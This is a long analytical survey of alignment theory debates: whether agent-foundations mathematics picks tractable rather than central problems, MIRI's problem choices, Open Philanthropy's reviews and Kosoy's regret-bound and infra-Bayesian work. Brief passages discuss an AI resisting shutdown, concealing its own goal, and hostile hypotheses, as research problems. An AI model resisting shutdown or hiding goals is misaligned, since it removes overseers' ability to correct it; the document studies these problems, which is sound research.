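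Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but he complained that in alignment the most *popular* work is bad too. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as they grow.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks selection makes failure certain. It is less reassuring about alignment than about AI in general, because sceptics of large models could eventually see them work. Nobody can see an alignment method succeed on a far more capable AI until such an AI exists. The comparison also benefits from hindsight, since people tell stories about the neglected ideas that worked and forget the others. It does not favour experiments over theory either, because a theorist can just as easily claim to have the unfashionable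 idea that will turn out to matter.

In the same exchange, Wentworth proposed testing whether the work would still be relevant after people had solved the rest of the alignment problem and several other things had changed in ways nobody can yet predict. A fix for one model's bad habits would probably fail this test, because the next model will be different. A result about every system that learns in a certain way has a better chance of passing, which is an advantage of mathematics.

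However, theorems such as those about AIXI may not help anyone aim a real AI, even though they will hold whatever companies build. To pass the test, theorists need some idea of what the rest of the solution looks like and where their theorem would fit. Another critic in the discussion said that researchers often defend their work as one part of a larger solution without knowing the other parts. The critic added that fitting into a larger solution is itself a demanding requirement, and that these researchers had not done the work needed to meet it. Theorists who gave this defence would have to meet the same requirement.

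Wentworth applies the test to individual lines of research, not to theory or experiment as a whole. He told Gao that interpretability was much closer to the field he wanted, and that it might plausibly handle the core problems given about ten times as much time as people seem to have. He called four other lines of research that Gao suggested basically useless, including human oversight of AIs and the study of models deliberately given a dangerous fault. But he made an exception for researchers in singular learning theory, whose work he thought was mainly valuable for interpretability.

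Benson-Tilsen thought that the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by repeated streetlighting, even if every computer disappeared, but that it would take a really long time. Most young sciences can work that way, but alignment has a deadline and depends on features of minds that nobody has yet thought of. Benson-Tilsen's charge is much weaker than Wentworth's because it accepts that streetlighting would eventually work.

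### How the exempted theorists responded

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but did not want the conference drawn into what he called a culture war. He found some interpretability methods exciting and thought research on debate was vitally important, so he disagrees with Wentworth about Bob. He thinks mathematical work is neglected and may be crucial, but he said that theory might come too late or never deliver, while more ordinary methods succeed. He also said that any theory that produces results will do so by engaging with ordinary methods. He worried that sweeping attacks on the rest of the field would make theory harder to promote.

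He also passed on a comment from Adam Shai, who thought that people who disagree with the mainstream have to show that they can do better. Shai warned that people, himself included, can easily be seduced by beautiful ideas, and that turning those ideas into an experiment or a model is one of the main ways to check them against reality. Following this advice gives theorists some protection against choosing questions for the mathematics alone, though they can also choose an experiment because it is easy.

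Kosoy liked the essay better, though she had some misgivings about how unpleasant it must be for the people it criticized. She thought Wentworth had left out MIRI. MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. Its extreme pessimism also sapped motivation, because people had to assume MIRI was wrong to see any point in continuing. This is a different explanation of why theory is small. Theorists may have left because the best-known institution in the area lost hope, even if their own work was going well.

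Kosoy also criticized how MIRI had worked, citing, among other faults, insularity, too little attention to earlier research, and "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers". The last criticism is close to the selection claim. She had mostly kept quiet about such faults while MIRI was funding her research, although it never pressured her. In a small field with few funders, other theorists may have similar reasons to keep quiet about their doubts.

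Kosoy considers mathematical theory, together with experiments designed to test or inform it, more or less necessary for avoiding streetlighting, but not sufficient. Most experimental alignment research fails this standard by definition, while theory remains eligible, so the standard cannot show that theorists avoid the problem. Kosoy agreed with Wentworth that recruits should mostly have doctoral-level skills or higher. She also saw plenty of room for strong mathematicians who could solve fairly well-defined problems, even if they contributed little to the concepts. That division of labour is sensible, but under the selection model, work on well-defined problems would be expected to grow fastest.

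Readers still disagreed about the essay when LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth posted it, held its annual review of posts from 2024. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, 363 people voted. One reviewer gave the essay −4 points and wrote that about 80% of it was a man who likes physics-style research complaining that other people have different taste. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical backgrounds of people at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another reviewer disliked the armchair psychology and saw no insight in a proposal to recruit cleverer people.

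A third reviewer gave it +4, praising the flinching model and the criticism of recruitment, but thought that researchers with well-developed taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem. Curiosity complicates the selection claim because a mathematician who follows it may ignore both what is easy and what is needed, and could spend years on a very hard question unrelated to alignment.

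### People and money

Estimates of how common streetlighting is vary widely. One commenter on the essay had met between 100 and 200 AI safety people in two years and thought the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. The sceptic about flinching thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the big problem. The two move in different circles, but they also disagree about what counts as useful work, and a larger sample would not settle that disagreement.

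*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) provides the best available counts. It estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, and that most of the industry funds them. This fits Wentworth's picture of a field dominated by work with visible results. But AI companies would employ most of these people anyway, because customers want models that follow instructions. The figure also gives the group's size at one moment, while the selection model is about who leaves. The review's compilers acknowledge that they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry.

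The review also sorts research programmes by which supposedly central problems they could address. It counts 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility. The hard problems have therefore not been abandoned, at least on paper, but a programme may contain one person or fifty, and the counts don't show whether any of them are making progress. The reviewer who gave Wentworth's essay −4 said that the field was growing every year, including many agent foundations approaches. That is evidence against the version of the model in which nobody joins, but it is compatible with the version in which newcomers keep arriving and most of those working on the hard problem soon leave.

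Public money is now available for theory as well. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, one of the project's lists of wanted work, draws on both singular learning theory and Kosoy's programme. One stated hope is to "frame alignment problems in more tractable terms". A critic could cite this as an admission of streetlighting, although making hard problems tractable is the purpose of most theories. AISI also asks for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, instead of idealised ones that no computer could implement. If AISI insists on this, researchers will find it harder to succeed by assuming the difficulty away.

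Some of the questions on the list are much easier than others. UK AISI asks what measurable sign would show that a model is concealing a goal of its own, and how to tell when training has produced an inner process with its own objective. It also asks why certain batch sizes work best, where a batch is the set of examples a network processes before each adjustment. It says it includes this question because nobody knows whether such gaps between theory and practice are harmless. A researcher with a short grant would be wise to choose the question about batch sizes. The fund could replace the invented retention rates with real ones by recording which question each applicant started on and what they were working on three years later.

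## Is mathematical theory itself a form of streetlighting, MIRI's included?

Wentworth mostly exempts theorists from the charge, but Tsvi Benson-Tilsen does not. In a 2024 exchange with Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory, he said that nearly all alignment research since about 2004 had been streetlighting. He included the work of MIRI's agent foundations team, where he had been a researcher and had made the same argument in meetings by 2018 or 2019. He knows the mathematics well, having co-written MIRI's 2016 paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

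His evidence comes from conversations in which he asks theorists how their daily work connects to making an AI that is useful and doesn't kill everyone, and then questions their answers. In his reconstruction, the theorist usually admits to not knowing how to make an aligned AI, but names a broad topic that seems relevant, such as planning, preferences or reasoning under uncertainty. The theorist has a formal version of one small part of that topic, which is mathematically interesting, philosophically intriguing or easy to test with a program. The theorist plans to work on it for a week, a month or a year, then ask what it has revealed about the whole topic. Theorists defend this as the way all science advances, arguing that important problems turn up everywhere, so people who follow what is interesting and tractable will reach them in time.

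Benson-Tilsen calls this streetlighting in a very broad sense that covers most of mathematics, science and technology, and he thinks it is "largely correct". He objects that it is probably too slow for alignment, and that researchers might go faster by staying closer to the central philosophical questions. So he makes the selection claim and the pace claim, but not the bearing claim.

He quotes no theorist, and someone who disagreed with him might summarise the same conversations differently. But his reconstruction does show where tractability affects what theorists work on. They choose a topic because it seems relevant, then choose a small part of it because they can formalise that part. This is harmless if the part is typical of the whole, but it is a problem if they can formalise the part only because it leaves out the difficulty, as AIXI leaves out the fact that an agent is part of its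 world.

### Minds and the moon

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, gives a reason to think this often happens. Minds are big and complicated, their parts depend on each other, and nobody yet knows how to think about many of their features. People who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" avoid these difficulties. His example is someone who studies a chess-playing AI for a while and then realises it is too simple to reveal much about minds. That person should conclude that anything insufficiently like a mind will have the same defect.

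This comes close to the bearing claim when applied to MIRI's toy agents. If the models omit whatever makes minds hard to align, proving more theorems about those models may never produce an answer. But Benson-Tilsen does not say which features of minds the theorems miss, and in the same passage he describes such work as ordinary science, which he considers great but too slow.

In the discussion below the post, he compared alignment to getting to the moon from ancient Greece. In his analogy, most current alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and some interpretability research is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations work is "mathematicians screwing around". He considers that healthy and thinks it does build towards calculus, which the rocket builders will need, but only after a very long time.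 He also imagines some unknown approach that would get the Greeks to the moon in a hundred years.

The real history fits this quite well. Apollonius studied ellipses around 200 BC, and Kepler found that planets move in them about 1,800 years later. Greek geometry was relevant to spaceflight, although no Greek could have known it. Yudkowsky has used a similar comparison to support MIRI's research. Rice and Manheim (2022) note in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* that he likened aligning an AI without a better understanding of minds to flying to the moon without having invented calculus. Both Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen think the underlying theory is necessary, but Benson-Tilsen is concerned with how long it may take.

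### What would replace the mathematics?

Dai thought the problems were simply very hard, and did not see what Benson-Tilsen's story had to do with streetlighting. Benson-Tilsen had wanted to explore a different direction and failed to persuade his colleagues, which may have been reasonable of them. Dai asked what corresponded to the streetlight, why anyone should believe the team had searched the lit area too much, and how Benson-Tilsen could see in the dark.

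These are fair questions, because a hard problem and a badly chosen one can both lead to years of slow progress. The obvious way to tell them apart is to put comparable effort into another method, which nobody has done. Benson-Tilsen said he was not a good enough thinker to do it alone and had found nobody to try it with.

He believes that people's half-formed concepts and intuitions about minds contain a lot of unused guidance, and that researchers could make progress by working out how these bear on each other. He pointed to a 2023 essay of his, but admitted that its proposed solution was little more than a few guesses about method. Another commenter asked what would be left if researchers set aside most settled philosophy, anything they can test (because it is too tied to particular models), and mathematics (because it proves things only from assumptions that nobody has yet). The commenter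 wanted to know what would hold the remainder together and keep it from becoming entirely self-referential.

The 2025 post offers a partial answer. Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to play a game in which they propose a design for a safe AI and then look for the fundamental reason it cannot work. They should mostly propose complete designs, since someone working on one component can assume that another will handle the difficulty. After several failures, they should guess at a general rule, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and try to refute that too. The game can show that a philosophical argument is wrong without an experiment, but a group with the same blind spots could miss the flaw.

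When a reader suggested that he debate one of the theorists, Benson-Tilsen agreed, but he wasn't sure they would disagree, because many of the theorists might admit that their work could take a very long time. He called his own position "basically just a guess about methodology about theory". The claim that mathematics is too slow does not depend on that guess. But if nothing faster exists, the slowness is a reason to seek more time, not to abandon the mathematics. He partly draws this conclusion himself, since he thinks stopping research on more capable AI matters more than technical alignment work.

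### How MIRI chose its problems

MIRI (2015) explained how it chose problems. It first asked what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. It then kept only problems that mathematicians could already work on productively, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. Soares, who wrote the explanation, thought these three filters were usually uncontroversial and spent the rest of it defending the opening question.

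Benson-Tilsen's charge is about the first filter. Suppose the opening question produces ten problems, and MIRI works on the three that current mathematics can address. If the core difficulty of alignment is among the other seven, nothing in the procedure will reveal the mistake, because the filter has already removed them. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this risk for a practical reason. Most of the work of aligning a very capable AI cannot begin until someone has a working design for one, so they looked for work that could start before then. They also considered whether others were already working on a problem. They thought program verification, which means proving that software does what its specification requires, was absolutely crucial, but left it out because an active community was already studying it.

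Soares also used the opening question to separate problems that people could solve with unlimited computing power from those they couldn't. Image recognition is in the first group. If an indestructible box displayed pictures with questions about them and scored the answers, a limited version of AIXI could learn to answer very well. It would be extremely slow, but programmers know how to write it.

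MIRI's researchers do not know how to write a program that makes diamonds, even for a computer the size of Jupiter. AIXI uses only the score that each of its hypotheses predicts, whereas a diamond maker would have to look inside the hypotheses. MIRI arrived at ontology identification, the problem of finding what a goal refers to inside an AI's model of the world, by asking what was missing, before it had any mathematics that would solve the problem. This counts against the selection claim, because ontology identification is part of the hard core of alignment.

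Available tools had more influence on how the team studied its problems. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) wrote that MIRI studied uncertainty about logical statements mainly because so many tools for handling such statements already existed. He did not expect advanced AI to be based on logic. He wrote that the team mostly followed a strategy of "tugging on loose threads" rather than working backwards from imagined disasters, and he thought its most interesting results came from easy problems in unusual areas. This is very close to the answer that Benson-Tilsen later reconstructed, including the defense that the practice is common across the sciences.

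Soares also gave a reason for caring about logical uncertainty in particular. Let *f* be a function that takes a number representing an AI's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the AI takes that action. The AI has to find an input that makes *f* large, but it cannot calculate *f* exactly, so it must estimate the output. A theory of logical uncertainty would explain how to estimate the output of a definite mathematical function without computing it. Decision theory is needed to define "if the AI takes that action", and therefore to specify *f*. Soares found it worrying that nobody could do either properly, even in principle.

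The argument shows that the mathematics is relevant to how an AI reasons. It is less convincing that the mathematics is relevant to alignment, because it assumes an AI that already optimises the function its makers intended. An AI with a terrible goal would need to estimate its own *f* just as much.

The history of logical induction is better evidence about how the team worked. MIRI researchers first had two separate methods. One kept probabilities consistent with logical relations between claims, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, it should be as confident that some distant digit is a 3 as that it is a 5, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. Soares found neither method particularly compelling alone. The simple ways of achieving each were incompatible,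 and trying to combine them led to logical induction. The researchers used two easier results to reach a harder one instead of settling for the easier ones. But this is one success, chosen by the head of the institute, and it doesn't show how the team worked on the lines of research that failed.

In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky attached little value to difficult proofs. He wrote that where MIRI's mathematics looked hard, the researchers were flailing around in a confusing subject, and that any technique that ended up in a real AI would probably have a very simple core. His example was Stuart Armstrong's proposal to make an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. MIRI researchers found that the proposal did not work, but Yudkowsky still counted the work as progress because the next designer would know there was a problem to solve. This closely resembles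 the game that Benson-Tilsen recommends, so Benson-Tilsen's philosophy and MIRI's mathematics are closer than his criticism suggests.

### What outsiders made of it

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, examined five results that MIRI considered among its best. It consulted four technical advisers and eight academics, and staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Some advisers thought versions of the work could be very valuable. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years.

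The clearest example of the bearing claim in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) concerns a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Each new version must be able to check its own successor in the same way. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of any real power cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot prove that its own standard of proof is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar instead built a tower of checks by assuming that some extremely large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Anything the inner system can prove using *n* of these is true if *n* + 1 of them exist, so a longer tower needs a stronger assumption.

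An outside reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One internal reviewer thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research. This reviewer expected future AIs to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, and so thought the problem would probably never arise. The other internal reviewer also doubted the problem would arise, but rated the paper about as promising as other AI safety proposals.

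Soares answered that rules of thumb will probably work badly if they approximate a method that would itself fail. But he agreed that people probably couldn't prove strong claims about the AIs they build. He also noted that humans mostly manage to trust their own reasoning without inaccessible cardinals. The paper may help explain why some kinds of self-trust fail, but its relevance depends on an analogy between proof and ordinary reasoning that nobody had tested.

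The lukewarm reviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because good theory might have received them too. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time to absorb the reasons for the work. Soares gave a 55% chance that the internal reviewers would judge the Fallenstein and Kumar paper bad on its importance for AI risk, and a 15% chance that they would judge it good. But Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. That judgement looks stronger ten years later, because the most capable AIs are all products of deep learning.

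Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts in 2017. He gave a mature version of this research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment work took place, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for alternatives. Among these, he favoured training AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair one. The closest example, AIXI, had apparently had no practical application, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him it inspired them. Even so, he wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size, since few others would do such work.

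Dewey and his colleagues also spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed argument for the research, one that MIRI would recognise as its own. They fell back on a simple argument, that people who do not understand what they are building will make mistakes, and that with advanced AI even small mistakes may be catastrophic. Soares replied that he expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once, and did not expect each research problem to match a particular failure. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to say what result would show that a given problem was the wrong one to work on.

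Rice and Manheim found the same vagueness five years later, and separated four arguments that people had been conflating. The most modest is that the research is somewhat useful for safety. Another is that nobody can align an AI while so confused about what agents are. The remaining two require an exact theory. The third argument is that such a theory should let people build, from scratch, at least one AI whose actions they can understand and predict. The fourth, more ambitious, is that it should let people understand and predict the actions of any AI that anyone builds.

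Dewey's doubts count heavily against both of the exact versions. If companies build advanced AI from neural networks, a theory of some other design will help only if it leads them to change designs. Soares hoped that basic research could affect which kind of AI came first, and he identified this as one of his main disagreements with Open Philanthropy's advisers. The argument from confusion survives Dewey's doubts because people can become less confused without an exact theory, but it is the hardest of the four to test.

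Richard Ngo doubted in 2018 that an exact theory of intelligence was possible. Physicists can define momentum in an equation, but biologists cannot define evolutionary fitness that way because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, and that many people drawn to agent foundations wrongly treated it like momentum, an attitude he called realism about rationality. He later added that some concepts stop making sense when pushed to their limit, as with "perfect fitness" and possibly perfect rationality.

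Demski replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness. The theory of evolution is valuable to biologists even though nobody can write down an organism's fitness, and MIRI was looking for a comparable theory. He said that agent foundations had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from older decision theory and was trying to break it down. Logical induction, for example, describes how a reasoner with limited computing power improves over time. This defense lowers the standard the theory has to meet. Evolutionary theory explains a great deal about birds but would not help much with designing a better one, and alignment researchers have to design something.

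In a comment on a 2025 post, Ngo wrote that his position had since moved dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised.

### The missing feedback

Benson-Tilsen wants theorists to rely less on mathematics and experiments, while others complain that theorists already do too few experiments. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) provoked a long exchange about this by describing how he works. He reads mathematics books, paces around thinking, and tries to formulate and prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next. Powerful agents do not exist yet, it would be dangerous to create one, and he thinks current AI models do not show what he is trying to understand. He believes people already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it.

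Altair hopes that agency will turn out to be like computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove important things about it without using a machine, and they designed general-purpose programming languages before any general-purpose computer existed.

A critic replied to the original post that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. The critic added that computation may be unusual in having a neat definition, since many other intuitive concepts have resisted one. The critic also thought that Altair had plenty to test a theory on, because humans are fairly general agents and current AI models are easy to question. If a theory explains neither, the critic saw little reason to expect it to apply to the first very powerful AIs.

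Another reader cited relativity, information theory and Turing machines as ideas that came more from thought than experiment, and pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that scientists can discover when an experiment has led nowhere, but a mathematician who never compares a model with the world can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing.

Altair thought the critic had exaggerated his position, because by "experiments" he did not mean all contact with reality. He said he worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched the world, and that he would look for concrete ways to apply a theory once he had one that made strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. He told another critic, who had compared agent foundations to string theory, that he wanted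 a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

Until then, Altair has to judge his work mainly by whether his definitions fit what he already knows about agents, and by what other researchers say about his ideas. These checks can catch a bad definition, as when the five-and-ten problem shows that one natural account of decision-making gives an absurd result. They are much worse at catching a definition that everyone in the field finds natural but that does not describe the AIs companies build. Altair's colleagues probably share many of his intuitions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

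Altair had said that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two readers doubted this in the discussion, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics set by David Hilbert. If so, Turing chose the work that became the favourite precedent for agent foundations for mathematical reasons, and it still bore on the practical problem. That is evidence against inferring the bearing claim directly from the selection claim. But it is no reason to expect other such work to prove useful, because people don't cite as precedents the many problems in pure mathematics that never helped anyone build anything.

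### Is later theory more exposed?

The selection claim probably applies more to the later programmes than to MIRI's. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics were already established in statistics and physics when alignment researchers took them up, so the tool clearly came before the problem. MIRI at least began by asking what nobody could do, and then turned to logic.

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics can get more feedback than work on ideal agents, because researchers can test their claims on trained neural networks. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein could reasonably say that there was no working design to study. That excuse is much weaker for theorists who still work on ideal agents, because AI systems now plan, use tools and pursue tasks for hours.

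A lecturer who introduced agent foundations to a university audience in Tokyo complained that he or she had found few serious attempts to test the theories on current language models. The theories are supposed to apply to any agent, the lecturer argued, so researchers should be able to check whether a model updates its beliefs as one theory describes, or contains the structures another predicts. The lecturer thought it would be worth knowing either that the mathematics applied or why it didn't. A theorist can answer that today's models are not yet the relevant kind of agent, but should then be able to say in advance what would make a later model qualify.

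## Does Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda follow the problem or the mathematics?

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the closest of the later programmes to MIRI's work. Like MIRI, Kosoy starts from an ideal agent and asks what is wrong with it. She hopes the theory will let people prove that a particular AI design pursues its user's goals, under assumptions they could check. So far she and her colleagues have mostly proved theorems about how well certain learners perform. Nobody has yet proved the theorems about goals, so the charge of streetlighting depends largely on whether the theorems about performance lead to them.

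### From safety conditions to algorithms

Steven Byrnes calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first" in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. She first writes down a precise condition that would make an algorithm safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. Many other alignment researchers start with a kind of algorithm that might become very capable, such as a neural network, and look for ways to make it safe.

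The proofs are usually about regret, which is the gap between the score a learner gets and the score it could have got if it had known its environment from the start. A regret bound is an upper limit on this gap. If the limit after *T* rounds grows like √*T*, the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√*T*. Ignoring constants, that is 1% of a round's reward after 10,000 rounds and 0.1% after a million. If regret grows in proportion to *T*, the average does not shrink towards zero.

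A regret bound makes an AI safe only if the score measures something people want. One of Kosoy's proposed conditions is the Hippocratic principle, that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's standards, than if the user had carried on alone. In her example, the AI and the user share a keyboard, and the AI learns what the user tends to do. Suppose the user's behaviour has at most a 1% risk of causing disaster in the next hour. The AI draws five courses of action at random from those the user might take and picks the one it expects to turn out best. Even if it always mistakes a disastrous option for the best one, the risk is at most 5%. The AI takes over only if it calculates that the expected benefit outweighs this extra risk. The argument covers only what the AI types, so someone would also have to stop it from acting in other ways, such as by breaking into the operating system.

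Byrnes was suspicious of how easily this approach seems to handle problems such as an AI resisting being switched off. If resisting would earn a bad score, and a theorem guarantees a good score, then the AI won't resist. Kosoy compared this to cryptography, where a security proof covers every attack the model allows, including attacks nobody has thought of. Byrnes expects that very capable AIs will have to plan their own thinking, and that they may pick up goals of their own as they learn. If so, nobody could prove a good regret bound for them without tackling that problem directly. Kosoy replied that the problem does appear in her framework, as hypotheses that describe hostile agents and that the AI might come to believe. She still needs a proof that the learner resists such hypotheses.

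### Traps and worlds too big to model

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy derives her list of problems from the failings of AIXI. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and its goals depend only on what it observes. It does well only on average over many possible worlds, so it may do badly in the actual one. It also treats its own viewpoint as special, and the theory gives no way to tell which other systems are agents or what they want.

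Proving regret bounds for a better agent involves two difficulties. The first is traps, which are irreversible mistakes. For example, a learner might have two buttons. In one possible world, pressing button A leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and pressing button B leads to a reward of 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. The learner must press one, and if it guesses wrong, it loses 1 per round forever. No learner can have a useful regret bound that covers both worlds. Most theorems in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or start again. Kosoy proved an earlier bound without either assumption by letting the AI hand decisions to a human adviser, but she had to assume instead that the adviser avoids traps and at least sometimes makes the best choice.

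The second difficulty is non-realizability, where the true world is not among the learner's hypotheses. Any agent smaller than its world faces this, and other agents as complex as itself make it worse. Brittany Gelb (2025) illustrates the problem in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* with a learner that assumes it is watching a biased coin. The sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the first seven tosses, the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, just before a run of eight tails. Because the runs keep doubling, its estimate never settles.

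A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether a learner needs to be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to calculate in general, but a learner can tell which function it faces by asking about a network in which every point is connected to every other. The first function would return the number of points, and the second would return 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it is very implausible that people could write down a set of hypotheses that a machine could feasibly learn from and that included an exact description of the universe. Any theory of an AI acting in the real world therefore has to deal with non-realizability.

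### Betting on every second toss

Kosoy's answer to non-realizability is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel and explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). It lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

Suppose a coin always lands heads on even-numbered tosses, and its odd-numbered tosses follow a rule too complicated for the learner to represent. Before each toss, the learner can pass or bet on heads, winning $1 if the coin lands heads and losing $2 if it lands tails. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 2/3.

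A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a probability and revises these as evidence comes in. Suppose it has only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.6. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 1.5^(*h* − *t*). If half of the odd tosses land heads, 100 tosses give 75 heads and 25 tails, and the factor is 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million. The learner is now almost certain of the second hypothesis, which is false. However the odd tosses land, its estimate of the chance of heads stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Even at 0.6 it expects to lose 20 cents on each bet, so it never bets, although it could win $1 on every second toss.

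An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The hypothesis "even tosses land heads" contains every distribution in which they do, whatever happens on the odd tosses. The learner judges each way of betting by its worst expected payoff over the whole set. A bet on an even toss wins $1 under every distribution, while a bet on an odd toss might lose $2. So the learner bets only on even tosses and is guaranteed $500 over 1,000 tosses.

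The learner also has to discover that this hypothesis is right. Suppose it first tries one rival hypothesis, that odd tosses always land heads. It wins $1 on each odd toss until one lands tails, then loses $2 and switches to the even tosses for good. However long the game lasts, it is never more than $2 behind a learner that bet on the even tosses from the start. This is a simple regret bound, and it needs no assumption about the rule behind the odd tosses. However, it compares the learner with the guaranteed $500, and someone who knew the rule behind the odd tosses could win more. If no useful partial rule were true, the guarantee could be worth nothing.

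Judging by the worst case also helps against opponents who can predict the learner. In another of Gelb's examples, a Bayesian called Bob can bet on a yes-or-no question, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. A predictor who knows how Bob will answer chooses the question from two, each equally likely to have either answer. Bob thinks he has an even chance, so he bets. But the predictor asks him a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, so he wins only when he would be right about both, which happens a quarter of the time. He loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian allows for such a predictor in its set of distributions and refuses to bet.

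### What the recent theorems assume

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved a regret bound for learners with hypotheses of this kind in bandit problems. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and its choices don't change the options available later. The questions she left open included whether the result extended to reinforcement learning and whether a computer could run such a learner efficiently, and a paper on each of these two followed.

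Appel and Kosoy (2025) took up the first in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. One of their motivating examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move, but the robot can only narrow down what people might do, and people may react to its past behavior. In their framework, each hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for each action, and nature can choose any of them, even adversarially. For tasks divided into episodes, with a limited number of states and actions, they proved a regret bound that grows roughly like √*T* over *T* episodes, whereas the best earlier bound grew like *T*^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound on average regret after a million episodes from 1% to 0.1%. Their algorithm is not efficient enough to be practical.

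*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case. Both the arms and the possible outcomes form balls, meaning solid spheres in any number of dimensions, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the chosen arm to the average outcome. The learner keeps a region containing the combinations of arm and outcome it has learned to expect. It picks the arm that looks best given this region, plays it repeatedly, and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls too far outside. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

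Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of about *T*^(2/3) for a version of the learner that plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound to about √*T*, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. The improved learner stops playing an arm as soon as it has enough evidence that its expectations were wrong.

They also proved that small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, an ordinary shape formed by all the ways of dividing probability among a fixed list of outcomes. In another of their examples, finding the best arm is easy for someone who knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

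The two papers share most of their main assumptions, but these serve different purposes.

| Assumption | Made for the problem or the proof? |
|---|---|
| At least one of the learner's partial hypotheses is true | The problem. It replaces the much less realistic assumption that the learner has a complete model of the world. |
| Nature may choose the worst outcome a hypothesis allows | The problem. Other agents may respond to the learner. |
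| The learner competes with a worst-case guarantee | Both. It suits a cautious agent, and competing with the best choice in hindsight can take exponentially long to learn. |
| Each round or episode starts afresh | The proof. It removes traps. |
| The reward is a known function of what the learner does and observes | The proof. It leaves out goals about things the learner can't observe. |
| Arms and outcomes form balls (Kosoy and Pathak only) | The proof. It makes the calculation feasible. |

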